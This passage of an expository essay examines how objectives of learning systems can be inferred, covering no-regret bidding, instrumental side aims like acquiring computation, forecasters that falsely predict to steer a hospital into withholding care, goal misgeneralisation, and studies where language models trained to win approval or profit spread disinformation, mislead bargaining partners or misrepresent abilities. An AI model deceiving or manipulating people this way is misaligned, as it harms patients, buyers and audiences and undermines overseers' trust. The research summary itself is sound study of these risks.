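
Many sets of payoffs satisfy this equation, including some that describe opposite aims.

| What the matcher might want | *u*(HH) | *u*(HT) | *u*(TH) | *u*(TT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To match | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Not to match | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The mismatcher to show heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outguessing system can reveal more about its objective while it is cycling than after it settles. If the mismatcher leans towards heads with *y* = 0.5, a matcher learning with steps of η = 0.1 raises *x* by 0.05 if its payoffs reward matching and lowers it by 0.05 if they reward mismatching. With either of the last two sets of payoffs, *x* doesn't change. But we still can't learn the size of the stakes, because doubling the payoffs and halving η would produce the same play.

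Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, found a way to infer values from bids that keep changing. They assume only that a bidder has low regret compared with any fixed bid. If a click is worth *v*, then for every alternative bid *b*,

*v* × Δ*P*(*b*) ≤ Δ*C*(*b*) + ε

where Δ*P* is the change in clicks from using *b* throughout, Δ*C* is the change in cost and ε is the regret.

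Suppose a higher fixed bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks a week for an extra $18, and a lower one would have lost 30 clicks and saved $15. If the advertiser had no regret, a click must be worth at most 90 cents, or it should have bid more, and at least 50 cents, or it should have bid less. Allowing $3 of regret widens the range to between 40 cents and $1.05. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that an analyst doesn't usually know how low a bidder's regret is, so the bids identify a set of possible pairs of value and regret.

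Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of bids from nine accounts on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used algorithms. For each advertisement, they picked the value that implied the least regret relative to the possible earnings. Bids averaged about 60 per cent of these estimated values. In a typical account, the bids for nearly 30 per cent of advertisements were consistent with a fixed value and almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

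The researchers interpret the larger regrets as a sign that the algorithms were still learning. But their method assumes that a click was worth the same all week, and a change in that value partway through could also produce bids that no single value explains. The method can show that constantly changing bids are consistent with a stable objective, but not that the objective was stable. It also recovers the value the program was using, and the owner might have given the program a false one.

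Low regret is less informative in rock-paper-scissors. The two copies whose throws repeated every six rounds would have had zero regret whether they wanted to win or to lose. An observer could tell these aims apart only by looking at how each throw depended on the one before.

### Side aims

The objective "beat whoever is there" favours some states of the world against almost any opponent, even though it favours no particular number of heads. A system that aims to keep winning can benefit from more computation, from being hard to predict and from facing opponents who are easy to predict. These side aims are the best reply to the sceptic, because they give the objective some content that doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

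Hibbard's theorem about predictors and evaders shows why computation helps, and he was concerned about what this would do to people. Financial markets, warfare and politics all contain versions of the prediction game, so he expected better AI to concentrate power and wealth in a small group of humans rather than take control from humans altogether. He suggested that such a contest might already help explain growing income inequality, but his experiments with lookup tables provide no evidence about incomes.

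In matching pennies, the value of an opponent's predictability is easy to calculate. If the mismatcher shows heads 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, a matcher who always shows heads gains an average of 0.2 per round, so the matcher could profitably give up to that much per round to encourage the habit.

A side aim can look like a goal in its own right. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect its target only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target, provided we allow any preference over either. Suppose a trading program decides today how much computation to buy, and this decision affects next month's profit only through the amount bought. By their measure, the program would be at least as goal-directed towards the amount of computation as towards profit.

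Whether a real system pursues side aims depends on what it can do and what objective it is trained to pursue. The Bell Labs machines could choose only between two moves, so they had no way to acquire more relays. Fornasiere and colleagues call the actions available to a system its affordances, and treat limiting these as a separate safeguard from removing its goals. The objective's time span also matters, because a system whose objective covers only the current round gains nothing from an advantage in the next one.

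### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system rewarded only for accuracy may benefit from making the world easier to predict. A forecast can change the outcome it describes when people act on it. For instance, a forecast of high inflation can change how people spend, and so change inflation. Perdomo and colleagues named this effect performative prediction in 2020.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. If the system predicts 90 per cent, these patients get extra care and only 20 per cent die. If it predicts 20 per cent, they don't get extra care and 90 per cent die. No forecast comes true, and a system trained by repeated small corrections would keep moving its forecast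 back and forth across the threshold, though its objective would always be accuracy.

A system that could find the most accurate forecast would choose exactly 70 per cent. The patients then get no extra care and 90 per cent die, which gives an average squared error of 0.13. A forecast just above 70 per cent would save most of them but have an error of 0.41. Rewarding accuracy therefore favours the forecast that leads to more deaths.

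The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. The outcome is easier to predict without extra care, when the risk of death is 90 per cent, than with it, when the risk is 20 per cent. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, an accurate forecast averages −0.33 without extra care and −0.50 with it. The system therefore scores better if it falsely predicts that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent, because the hospital then withholds the care and never discovers that the forecast was false. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that, if the hospital always chooses the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster.

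Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

*Sᵢ* = *s*(*pᵢ*) − the average of *s*(*pⱼ*) over the other forecasters *j*

Steering the hospital towards a predictable option no longer helps, because it raises everyone's score equally. Suppose the hospital goes by the more favourable forecast for each option, and two forecasters both claim that extra care would raise the risk to 95 per cent. Each scores zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the hospital provides the care. The honest forecaster then scores −0.50 − (−2.41) = 1.91, and the other loses the same amount. Hudson proves that every equilibrium leads to the best choice, and that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can give forecasters the incentive to be honest.

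The feature that made "beat whoever is there" look empty is useful here, because forecasters who want to beat each other have no reason to prefer one outcome for the patients. But the rule still gives each forecaster a reason to make its rival less accurate if it can, since the rival loses points for errors. The theorem doesn't cover such interference, and it assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

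Hudson also tested the rule in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without it learnt to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving earlier than with the rule. Models trained with the rule became more accurate about all the actions. The rule could also remove manipulation that a model had already learnt.

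Fornasiere and colleagues propose to keep the consequences of a forecast out of training. They would ask the system how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for different answers. In the hospital example, it would report a 20 per cent risk if it answered 90 and a 90 per cent risk if it answered 20, and both forecasts would be correct. They acknowledge that checking such hypothetical forecasts during training is an unsolved problem.

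### Does training instil the given objective?

A system can do well in training while pursuing something that only coincided with success there. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in several simple games in 2022 and called it goal misgeneralisation. In one game, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learnt to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

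In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Collecting keys had become part of its objective rather than just a way to open chests.

An outguessing system could go wrong in the same way. If all its training opponents overused rock, aiming to throw paper would earn the same reward as aiming to win. Varied opponents help separate the two aims, but they can't rule out every other aim that fits the training.

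Language models that compete for approval provide a more practical test. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, each with a different biography, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience would think of both messages, which makes it a partial form of outguessing.

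The prompts instructed the models to stay truthful, but the training rewarded only winning. For each task, GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table shows the results of text feedback, measured as false product claims for the sales task and disinformation for the other two.

| Model and task | Wins against its untrained version | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
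|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, some of which are large because the starting rates were low. Llama's 14 per cent rise in false sales claims is about three or four extra messages in 1,024. Qwen's 189 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is more substantial, from about 17 messages to 49. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, so winning doesn't always require more of it.

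The paper's abstract also pairs Llama's 6.3 per cent sales gain with the 14 per cent rise in false claims, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised false claims by 5.7 per cent.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with facts such as age, income and education, training still increased false sales claims and populist language. But on average, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

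The models learned something about winning approval in general. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, which almost exactly matches the trained model's success rate with the simulated audience. So the objective "win the audience" predicts the trained model's behaviour fairly well, even with an audience that wasn't part of its training. The experiment doesn't show that the models came to value deception. False claims sometimes won and the training didn't penalise them, which would be enough to explain why the models made them.

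*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of bargaining, separates existing habits from the effects of training. Language models haggled over groceries for up to six rounds. Each buyer had a highest acceptable price and each seller a lowest, and a deal was always possible. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. The researchers ran 320 trials for each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

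GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying. The better-informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 with every model, so the models were already misleading before any training for profit. Misleading the other side didn't help them. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as seller got 29 per cent of the available gain and the less informed buyer got 70 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the informed side's tendency to give way to ambitious opening offers.

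Training the models to maximise their own profit made them better at bargaining but less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, they ended up bargaining aggressively, which favoured the seller and reduced the total gain below what the untrained models had achieved. Training thus strengthened a habit the models already had.

Permission to deceive and training for profit have different effects. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work deceived by default. Telling GPT-5 that deception was allowed made its bids more deceptive but didn't help it win more often. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), bidding agents could rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on their results. They developed ways to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts.

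In the market experiment in *LLM Evolution*, nobody told the agents how the market paid or gave them any feedback. In one version, they still came to use fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, and to give less accurate answers. No one had given them the objective of saving money at the expense of quality, though an observer might infer it from their behavior.
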